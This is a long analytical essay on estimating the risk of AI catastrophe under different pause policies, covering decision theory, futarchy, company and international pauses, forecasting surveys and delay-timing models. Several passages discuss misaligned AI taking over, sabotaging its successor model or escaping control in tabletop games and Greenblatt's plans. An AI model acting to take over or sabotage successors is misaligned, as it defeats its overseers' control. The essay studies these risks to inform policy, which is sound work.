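In 200 of another thousand hypothetical worlds, AI is hard to control and causes a frightening incident. The risk in these worlds is 60% without a pause and 45% with one. In the other 800, nothing alarming happens, and the risk is 10% without a pause and 5% with one. People pause in 90% of the worlds with an incident and 5% of those without one.

Of the 220 worlds with a pause, 83 (38%) end in catastrophe, compared with 88 (11%) of the 780 without one. Pausing appears to more than triple the risk, although it lowers the risk in both kinds of world. The risk would be 13% if every world paused and 20% if none did.

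In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to Anthropic's six-week delay. If that is right, the delay was not a bad sign in the way OpenAI's pause was.

The formula for baseline risk, which averages the risks under each policy, needs the evidential figures. In this example, 171 of the thousand worlds end in catastrophe, so the baseline is about 17%. Averaging the evidential figures, 38% and 11%, weighted by how often people pause, gives the same result. Doing the same with the causal figures, 13% and 20%, gives 18.5%, which is wrong. But a government deciding whether to pause should surely compare the causal figures. So a person may need two different numbers for "the risk if we pause", the evidential one to calculate her p(doom) and the causal one to decide whether to pause.

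### Evidence and causes in decision theory

People disagree about whether to base the choice on the causal figures. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in the 1960s, a person weighs each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others later developed causal decision theory, in which she considers only what the act would cause.

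Applied to the pause that changes nothing, the two theories use the same 10% and 60% and differ only in the weights. On the evidential theory, the risk of pausing is

Given a pause, the probability of good governance is 8/9 and the probability of bad governance is 1/9. With a risk of 10% under good governance and 60% under bad governance, the overall risk given a pause is 8/9 × 10% + 1/9 × 60%, or about 16%.

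On the causal theory, the quality of government is something a pause cannot change, so its probability stays where it was:

P(well governed) × 10% + P(badly governed) × 60% = 35%.

A president who follows causal decision theory would give up nothing for this pause. One who applied evidential decision theory without further thought would give up a great deal for it, even though she would gain only favorable evidence about her own government.

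Defenders of the evidential theory have an answer to this, which the philosopher Ellery Eells worked out in the 1980s. Unlike an outsider, the president knows a lot about how competent her government is, and she can notice what is making her want to pause. Once she takes this into account, she learns nothing new from the pause itself. If she already knows that her country is well governed, the risk is 10% whether or not she pauses, and under both theories she should save her money. This seems right for a person with good insight into her own motives. It's less convincing for a government, whose decisions come out of elections, agencies and bargaining that nobody fully understands.

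The usual reason for holding the evidential theory is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is almost never wrong has set out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. The causal theory recommends taking both, since the $1 million is already there or not, and the open box adds $1,000 in either case. The evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million.

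Something a little like this could happen between governments. Suppose the United States and China must each decide on the same day, without contact, whether to pause. The American president thinks China is 50% likely to pause. But the two governments have seen the same evidence and their advisers reason alike, so if she decided to pause, she would raise that estimate to 70%. Suppose also that the risk under an American pause is 5% if China pauses too and 35% if it does not. The risk if she pauses is then 14% on the evidential theory, which uses the 70% estimate, and 20% on the causal theory, which uses the 50% estimate.

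In practice, the two countries are unlikely to decide in isolation. If China would pause in response to an American pause, then the American pause causes China's, and both theories count the benefit. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious depends on this causal influence. The two theories will probably agree on most real choices about AI policy once people have used everything they know. The greater danger is that people use evidential figures without noticing.

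### Betting on policies

That mistake is central to a long dispute about government by betting. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which citizens vote on what they want and betting markets pick the policies that will achieve it. For each proposal, traders bet on what national welfare will be if the government adopts it, and separately on what it will be if the government doesn't. If the price is higher in the first market, the government adopts the proposal.

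A conditional bet is cancelled if its condition fails. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame, on condition that Dynomight gives up the pseudonym. A trader buys the contract for 12 cents. If Dynomight is still pseudonymous at the end of 2027, the trader gets the 12 cents back. If Dynomight has given up the pseudonym by then, the contract pays a dollar if Dynomight has come out against aspartame, and nothing otherwise.

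Dynomight argues that even if such a market gave flawless conditional probabilities, "conditional probabilities are the wrong thing", because they describe what to expect if we observe the condition, not what would happen if we brought it about. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) had already argued that conditional markets have all the problems of observational studies, in which researchers watch what people do without assigning them to groups. Others had made the point earlier, including Anders_H (2015), who used an imagined American presidential election in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* and concluded that someone who follows causal decision theory can't use the markets' probabilities to make decisions.

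If traders bet on the example in which a pause doesn't change the risk, a contract that pays a dollar in case of catastrophe should cost about 16 cents if there is a pause and 51 cents if there isn't. (In practice, they would have to bet on a measurable warning sign, because a catastrophe might prevent the winners from collecting.) A government that based its decision on these prices would pause, and would accept all the drawbacks of delay for no benefit.

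An example with two coins suggests that futarchy's prices can rank policies in the wrong order, which challenges the defence that prices need only get the order right, even if they are inaccurate. The market will choose which coin to toss, and a contract on that coin pays a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that the side is heads. Suppose a trader expects somebody to find out which side it is before the market chooses. If it is heads, B's price will rise, the market will choose B, and her contract on B will pay a dollar. If it is tails, B's price will fall, the market will choose A, and she will get her money back. She can hardly lose, so she should pay much more than 60 cents for a contract on B. If the decision comes while traders still expect the discovery, the market will choose B, even though A is more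 likely to land heads.

Policies gain from this when their effects are uncertain now but may become clear before the decision. A pause could well be such a policy, since a few months of negotiation might show whether China would cooperate.

Hanson, who replied to Dynomight in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* on his blog Overcoming Bias, thinks the problem is real but fixable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the same blog, he recommends setting a clear time for the decision, measuring prices over a short, known period, and paying more for information just before that period so that any news comes out in time. This would help in both examples. As the chance of further news disappears, the price of coin B should fall back to 59 cents. If everyone knows that the government will simply obey the market at noon on Friday, a pause is no longer a sign of good government, so the prices for pausing and not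 pausing should both move towards 35 cents.

Hanson's other remedy is to make decisions at random. If a lottery decides whether to adopt a policy, the decision carries no information about anything else, so prices conditional on the lottery's outcome reveal causal effects. Acting at random has large downsides, so Hanson suggests a milder version: randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with one might still be somewhat biased.

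In 2022 Dynomight, too, had suggested randomising. Participants in the debate have worried that this would tie up traders' money for almost nothing. If a lottery makes only one decision in a thousand, and bets count only in that case, traders just get their stakes back 999 times out of a thousand. One suggestion was to run a thousand markets on different questions, pick one at random to settle, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

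*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the confusion between conditional and causal probabilities would be enough to cripple futarchy on its own, which is a harsher view than Hanson's. Hanson seems to be right about everyday policies, because a city loses little by turning down one good parking scheme in twenty. Rejecting an international pause could do far more harm. In the example where a pause lowers the risk from 20% to 13%, a 5% chance of rejecting it at random adds 0.35 percentage points to the risk. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would be 28 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, a great deal of harm to accept for a better estimate.

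Forecasters can imagine that a coin toss forced governments to pause, and ask how risky the world would be then, rather than how risky a world with a pause is. A forecaster who gives a lower risk for a world with a pause than for one where the coin toss forced it has been counting good government, or something like it, as a benefit of pausing. The coin toss settles only whether people pause, so it still leaves open who pauses and how well they do it.

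### One company, one country or everyone

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built "within a given jurisdiction", which could be the United States alone or much of the world. Whether a pause is a good idea can depend on the jurisdiction. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause, but he was less sure about a partial pause. These views are consistent because a global pause and a partial pause are different policies with different risks.

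The smallest kind of pause is one by a single company. Anthropic gives the standard argument against it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. In the July version, catastrophic risk covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. If one developer paused to improve safety while others trained and released models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

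Axios has called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather they all slowed down than none did, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do. The July letter from AI companies' employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes the same pressure on both companies and countries. A proposal for a pause mechanism, summarised by Fudan University, would therefore have leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with checks that they had all stopped.

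A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the choice with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone appears to double the risk, from 20% to 40%.

That comparison assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it doesn't stop. Suppose instead that it is one of three companies with equal chances. If it carries on, the risk is a third of 20% plus two thirds of 40%, or about 33%, so stopping adds only about seven points. If the other two would take more care with one fewer competitor, and their risk fell from 40% to 33% as a result, stopping would add no risk. Another commenter suspected that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if his own company is first. The risk of carrying on would then be about 27%, which makes the case against stopping stronger.

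Much therefore depends on how a company affects its rivals. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he believes that Anthropic also leads others towards safer practices, partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few of these messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. The existence of a safety-minded company isn't evidence for this causal claim, because the same worries about AI that led to Anthropic's founding may have made other developers more careful too.

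### The pause people would actually get

Even when everyone agrees on who should pause, "pause" can mean a well-designed policy or a bad one. "A bad implementation can make things worse", one signatory of the July letter warned. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns by individual companies were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wants companies to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls, which still seemed to him to be missing.

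Suppose a senator puts the risk of losing control to AI at 35% without a pause. She thinks a well-run worldwide pause would lower it to 10% and a leaky worldwide one to 30%, while a pause by her country alone would raise it to 45%. A bill before her would direct the government to seek a pause, without specifying which kind. If it passes, she expects a well-run worldwide pause with a probability of 20%, a leaky one with 50% and a pause by her country alone with 30%. The risk if the bill passes is then 2% + 15% + 13.5%, or 30.5%. Passing the bill would therefore cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points, much less than the 25 points people could cite by assuming a well-run worldwide pause.

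She might do more good by improving the bill than by passing it. If an amendment made the well-run pause 40% likely and the lonely one 10%, the risk would fall to 23.5%. The amendment would be worth seven points, more than the original bill. (These figures should also include the chance that an agreement breaks down later, which Lifland considers so important.)

Campaigning for a pause is different from enacting one, because the bill may not pass. Say that the senator's speeches would raise the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points. She can then expect them to reduce risk by 2% of 4.5 points, or 0.09 points. The expected downsides of the pause shrink in the same proportion, because the country bears them only if the bill passes. So if passing the bill is worthwhile, speaking for it usually is too. The exceptions come from the campaign itself, which might use up credibility that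 she will need later, as titotal feared, or fail to win a worldwide pause and leave her country pausing alone as a compromise.

Because the risk of a pause depends on who pauses, a company can consistently ask everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI companies were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The commenter who gave the 80% and 60% described Anthropic's position in much this way and called it rational. The position is also convenient, because it lets a company look cautious without falling behind its rivals. One could test the company's sincerity by checking how hard it works for a joint pause and what proof it would accept that others had stopped.

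### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has now slowed down slightly on its own by delaying its next pretraining run to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown.

A six-week delay in training delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues meanwhile. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. He and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low.

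By the same model, a less conspicuous promise could have a larger effect. Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with AI research. If it did this throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, AI that fully automates AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters expect this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these delays are medians of very wide ranges.

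They also measure time rather than risk. Someone who thinks each year of delay removes ten percentage points of risk, spread evenly, would expect two or three days to remove less than a tenth of a point. But the benefits Amodei names don't depend on delay. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, or better alignment stops that model from sabotaging its successor, the risk falls even if powerful AI arrives no later. A much longer postponement might achieve less if the company uses the six weeks poorly.

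The effect of the delay also depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement might be "safety-washing". If the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, the delay would have changed almost nothing. Another reader thought such a public statement would be dangerous to fake, because an employee would probably expose it. The commenter with the illustrative odds noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

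An outsider who hears of the delay may reasonably become more optimistic, and by more than the two or three days alone would justify, because she has learned that the head of a leading company will give up some time for safety without being forced to by an accident. But most of her added optimism comes from what the delay reveals about Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to the delay itself when deciding whether other companies should copy it.

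### Risk beyond what rivals create

Companies have begun to distinguish in their own rules between the risk from one developer and the risk from all developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if protections fell behind capabilities. This was the kind of policy Christiano defended. The promise concerned the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever its rivals were doing. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

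Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite notes that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar ones. But the old policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if no one else did, and the writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

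Anthropic's current rules allow it to argue that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The company calls this marginal risk analysis and may rely on it even when the risk from the whole industry is high. If it does, it must also describe how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors, how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need the explicit agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk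 that others create.

OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. When it presented a later document on its legal duties, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

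Marginal risk is the risk difference for a single company's decision, meaning the risk if it releases a model minus the risk if it doesn't, given what everyone else will do. It is the right number for a company that can't influence the others, but it can understate the risk the companies create together when they all use it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and the risk of catastrophe is zero if none of them releases one, 30% if one does, 32% if two do and 33% if all three do. If all three release, each company can correctly say that its own release adds only one percentage point given the other two, even though together they have raised the risk from zero to 33%.

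No company in the example has made a mistake, but each has treated the others' risk as unavoidable, which is true only if it acts alone. An agreement among the three could remove all of that risk. Amodei's own theory is that good practices spread from one company to another. If Anthropic can influence its rivals this way, some of the risk they pose is avoidable, and Anthropic should count that influence when it works out how much risk its own release would add.

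Anthropic has tried to limit the problem with promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case about their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does. Its rules also allow it to pause in other circumstances. But the first promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen quickly in so close a race.

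## How risk under each policy is estimated, and how far to trust the estimates

Like p(doom), every estimate of the risk under a policy comes from somebody's judgement. Some people rely on their own knowledge of the field, while others play out scenarios or survey experts.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible responses to misaligned AI by how much political will they need:

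- Plan A: strong international cooperation gives people about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its lead over its rivals, two to nine months, on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems.
- Plan D: the company's leaders show little interest, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.
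- Plan E: hardly anyone makes an effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. His Plan A is separate from the AI 2040 scenario, which he later co-wrote, but both involve a delay of roughly a decade under an international agreement.

In his conversation with Shlegeris, Greenblatt gave 35% as his overall risk of takeover. If he held that view alongside his estimates for the five plans, the 35% is an average over the plans, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Moving from that expected mix to Plan A would then reduce the risk by 28 percentage points, to 7%. He also couldn't think Plan E is more than about 41% likely, because a higher chance would push the average above 35% even if Plan A accounted for all the remaining probability.

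Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on Plans C and D. These views are consistent because someone choosing what to work on must also consider which plans companies and governments are likely to follow, and how much one more person could improve them. A president who could order Plan A would not have this reason to settle for Plan C.

The 68-point gap between Plans A and E probably overstates what ten extra years would achieve. A world with enough political will for Plan A may also have more careful companies and better regulators, which would account for some of the gap.

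### Kokotajlo's 15%

Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under the AI 2040 version of Plan A, about twice Greenblatt's 7% for takeover, but total catastrophe may include more than takeover. Kokotajlo also worries about dictatorship and a third world war.

He has evidence closer to an experiment than most forecasters do. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that his group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play national leaders, company leaders and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. About ten begin with the assumption that the United States and China have informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these have gone much better on average. The organisers impose the agreement, so it isn't a sign that the imaginary governments were unusually competent, and the comparison avoids the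 confounding in Greenblatt's figures.

A few of the Plan A games still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent, made little progress on alignment for several years, and then sped ahead under a new American administration until misaligned AI took over. In another, people solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Three failures in ten games would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 7% and 65%. Because the person playing the AI systems in the standard exercises decides whether they are aligned, the games can teach people something about how governments behave under pressure, but not how hard alignment is.

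One can also check a figure like 15% by splitting it into parts. Lifland's estimates imply a chance of about 19% that an international deal dissolves within five years. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race, and that a collapsed deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off. If the risk after a collapse were 50%, collapses alone would contribute about 9.5 percentage points, leaving only 5.5 for everything else. Yet Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system, especially in the early years, and ranks a collapse second. For these views to be consistent with a 15% total, he must either expect the deal to last longer than Lifland expects, or think that the research done under it would make a renewed race much safer.

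### Asking 68 people about epidemics

A survey can show how a whole group's estimates change when the policy does. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Such an epidemic would be far short of extinction, but the survey also asked how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards, which is what someone choosing a policy needs to know.

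The median expert estimate was 0.3% with no conditions. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. Under these safeguards, developers would keep their most advanced models out of public hands and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the new ability added.

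The survey also shows how a baseline can go out of date while a conditional estimate still holds. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, then tested OpenAI's o3 model with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that it already matched such a team. The 0.3% baseline had relied on a forecast of slow progress that proved wrong within months of the survey. The 1.5% estimate already assumed the ability, so the discovery gave much less reason to revise it.

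Comparing the median risk estimates for two policies can hide the difference that experts expect between them. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 5% without safeguards, and at 0.1%, 2% and 3%, respectively, with them. The median is 2% in both cases, which suggests that the safeguards have no effect, although two of the three experts expect them to reduce the risk. Researchers should instead calculate the difference between each expert's two estimates, then take the median of those differences.

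Surveys about AI catastrophe in general are usually less specific about policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey made its estimates conditional on how fast AI progresses. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* is more specific about policy, because it compares two policies. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from 2025 to 2030. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With "pragmatic mitigations", they gave only five a chance that high.

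A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a low bar. The counts also don't show how much the risks fell, because a risk that went from 11% to 9% would drop off the list just like one that went from 40% to 5%. MIT FutureTech defines pragmatic mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI. One expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests, so a government couldn't tell from the answers which measures to adopt.

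### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from physics and the record of small strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

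Their main evidence for this is how widely the estimates vary. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

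Part of this objection is weaker for conditional figures. There are no past examples of superintelligence, but there are plenty of arms treaties, inspections and safety rules that forecasters can use to judge whether states would keep an agreement. Forecasters can't use those records to estimate how dangerous AI would be if the agreement held.

Conditional estimates are harder to check than baselines because people will follow only one policy and can never test the estimates for the others. The estimate for the chosen policy will face only one test, and if the result is extinction, nobody will be left to score it.

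Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can judge very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the first score better, it would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

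The second forecaster's habit could be disastrous when choosing between policies. If the true risk of extinction were 0.8% without a pause and 0.2% with one, she would report 1% in both cases, and the pause would appear useless even though it would prevent 48 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Her track record would give almost no sign of the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting. Comparing policies would not necessarily remove this bias. Suppose a group exaggerates every risk tenfold. If the true risks are 2% in a race and 1% under a pause, the group will estimate 20% and 10%. It will correctly conclude that the pause halves the risk, but it will put the reduction at ten percentage points instead of one. Under the formula for comparing two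 policies, it would then accept a pause with drawbacks up to ten times as large as the true reduction justifies.

Their last objection is political. They don't mind if companies use these forecasts privately, but they argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This applies to conditional estimates at least as much as to baselines, since a government would use conditional estimates to justify a restriction. But a conditional estimate also gives the public more to argue with. A citizen who hears that a treaty would cut the risk from 30% to 10% can ask what the treaty would prevent and why anyone would obey it, while a p(doom) of 20% on its own gives them little to question. A government that refuses to make such estimates will still follow some policy, and that policy may also impose risks on people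 who reasonably object to them.

### The die with three hidden sides

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes supplementing probabilities with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, and using the gap between them to measure ignorance. It argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. They might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But they know only that at least one of the six sides has a star, so CSET sets the Belief in a star at 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

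Whenever someone describes an AI risk, CSET wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help in interpreting an estimate like Kokotajlo's 15%, which could be based on solid evidence or on almost none.

But giving a separate range for each policy could hide the difference in risk between them. Suppose the star stands for a catastrophe, and a policy would sand the visible star off the die. This would lower the risk by exactly one sixth, whatever is on the hidden sides. Belief would fall from 1/6 to zero and Plausibility from 4/6 to 3/6. Because the two ranges overlap, a cautious official might conclude that nobody can tell whether the policy helps. If the policy instead put a blank sticker over one of the hidden sides, it would lower the risk by either one sixth or nothing.

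Fixing a known flaw in an AI system is more like sanding off the star, while pausing for fear of unknown dangers is more like applying the sticker. In both cases, an official would learn more by asking CSET's questions about the risk difference itself, namely how strong the evidence is that the policy would lower the risk and how strong it is that the policy wouldn't.

### Do the errors cancel?

The sanded die illustrates a common reply to people who distrust these numbers. Even if forecasters can't estimate the level of risk, they may be able to estimate how much it differs between two policies, because an error that affects both estimates equally cancels out when they subtract one from the other.

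Suppose a forecaster's estimates for a race and a pause each have a standard error of 20 percentage points. That means that about two times in three, such an estimate will be within 20 points of the truth, or at least of the figure she would reach with far better evidence. How far the errors cancel depends on their correlation, ρ, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The standard error of the difference is

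20 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

If the errors correlate at 0.9, this comes to about 9 points. If they are independent, it comes to about 28, so the difference is less certain than either estimate. The break-even point is a correlation of 0.5. If she estimates that a pause would lower the risk by 15 points and has no other information, she can be about 95% confident that it would lower the risk at all when the correlation is 0.9, but only about 70% confident when the errors are independent. (These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve.)

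The errors also need to be similar in size. Nobody has tried a worldwide pause on AI, so her estimate for the pause might have a standard error of 30 points and her estimate for the race only 10. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the difference would have a standard error of about 21 points.

A laboratory trial offers a rare test of the idea. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came in, to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

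| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The virologists' errors largely cancelled. Their medians were too high by 23 points for one group and 35 for the other, but the difference between them was too high by only 11. They had badly overestimated novices in general, and that mistake affected both predictions. Among all the forecasters, the medians were too high by 5 and 22 points, and the difference by 16. Here the main mistake was to expect too much help from the AI models, and since this affected only one of the predictions, subtraction couldn't remove it. (The trial was small, so the models may really have helped by a few points, but probably not by 15.)

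Someone comparing AI policies faces the same difficulty. Subtracting one policy's estimated risk from the other's removes mistakes about the world that both estimates share, but not mistakes about each policy's effects, which she is trying to learn.

Trials can at least correct some of those mistakes. Parry and colleagues also asked for the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters then estimated the same risk for various possible results of a 2026 repeat of the trial. If AI models raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, for instance, the median risk would be 0.7%. After the forecasters saw the real results and one another's forecasts, their answers to these conditional questions were much closer together. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, months of argument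 had changed few minds.

### What the estimates have in common

Errors in the risk estimates for two policies will tend to correlate if both estimates depend on the same unknown facts, such as how soon anyone could build superintelligence or whether it would want to take over. A forecaster's temperament has a similar effect, since a pessimist will probably overestimate the risk under every policy.

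Other facts matter mostly for one policy. Whether a secret project could go undetected greatly affects the risk under a worldwide pause, but has little effect on the risk in a race that everyone has already joined. Errors in the estimates for two policies can even go in opposite directions. Someone who overestimates how much researchers learn about safety from more capable models will be too optimistic about iterative deployment. If she also assumes that they learn little from older models, she will be too pessimistic about a pause.

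The difficulty of alignment affects every policy, so it might seem the ideal example of an error that cancels. But it also affects how much a pause can achieve. Suppose a forecaster considers three levels of difficulty equally likely and gives these risks of permanently losing control to AI:

| Alignment is | Risk in a race | Risk under a pause | Risk difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 2% | 1% | 1 |
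| hard but solvable | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| nearly impossible | 98% | 90% | 8 |

The risks in the two columns have a correlation of about 0.88. Each has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of about 39 points, but the difference between them has one of only 19, so comparing the policies removes about half of the uncertainty. But the average difference is just 18 points, so she still has little idea how much a pause would help. If she trusts the table, she can be sure only that it would help at least a little. That would be enough to justify a pause with very small downsides, but not one with large ones.

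The two estimates are correlated only to the extent that they share assumptions, so it's best to get both from the same person. If we compare Kokotajlo's risk of more than 50% for a race with Greenblatt's 7% for a ten-year international slowdown, the slowdown appears to remove more than 43 percentage points of risk. But some of that gap may only reflect Kokotajlo's greater pessimism. Kokotajlo's own estimate for Plan A is 15%, which makes the gap more than 35 points if he means roughly the same thing by "total catastrophe" and "loss of control".

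## Models of how long to delay

Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% both assume a delay of about ten years. Someone choosing the length would also want to know whether five years would do nearly as well, or whether thirty would be better. Several researchers have studied this by treating each possible launch date for superintelligence, such as today or 2040, as a separate policy with its own risk.

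Choosing how long to delay superintelligence means weighing two risks. Transition risk is the one-off risk people take when they launch it, which should fall as safety research advances. Background risk is the continuing yearly risk from other sources, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, that people face while they wait. A well-aligned superintelligence might remove most of this background risk, so delay prolongs people's exposure to it.

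### Binder's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Damon Binder with a minimalist model of this trade-off from 2021. Catastrophe here means human extinction. Let λ be the background risk per year, and let q(t) be the probability that a launch at time t goes well, so that the transition risk is 1 − q(t). The chance that humanity lasts until t is e^(−λt). The chance that it lasts until the launch and then survives the launch is therefore

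q(t) × e^(−λt).

A short wait raises the first factor, q, and lowers the second at the rate λ. Waiting is better as long as q's proportional growth rate is higher than λ. Suppose λ is 0.1% a year. If another year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%, people should wait. If it would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.05%, a gain of about 0.05%, they should launch.

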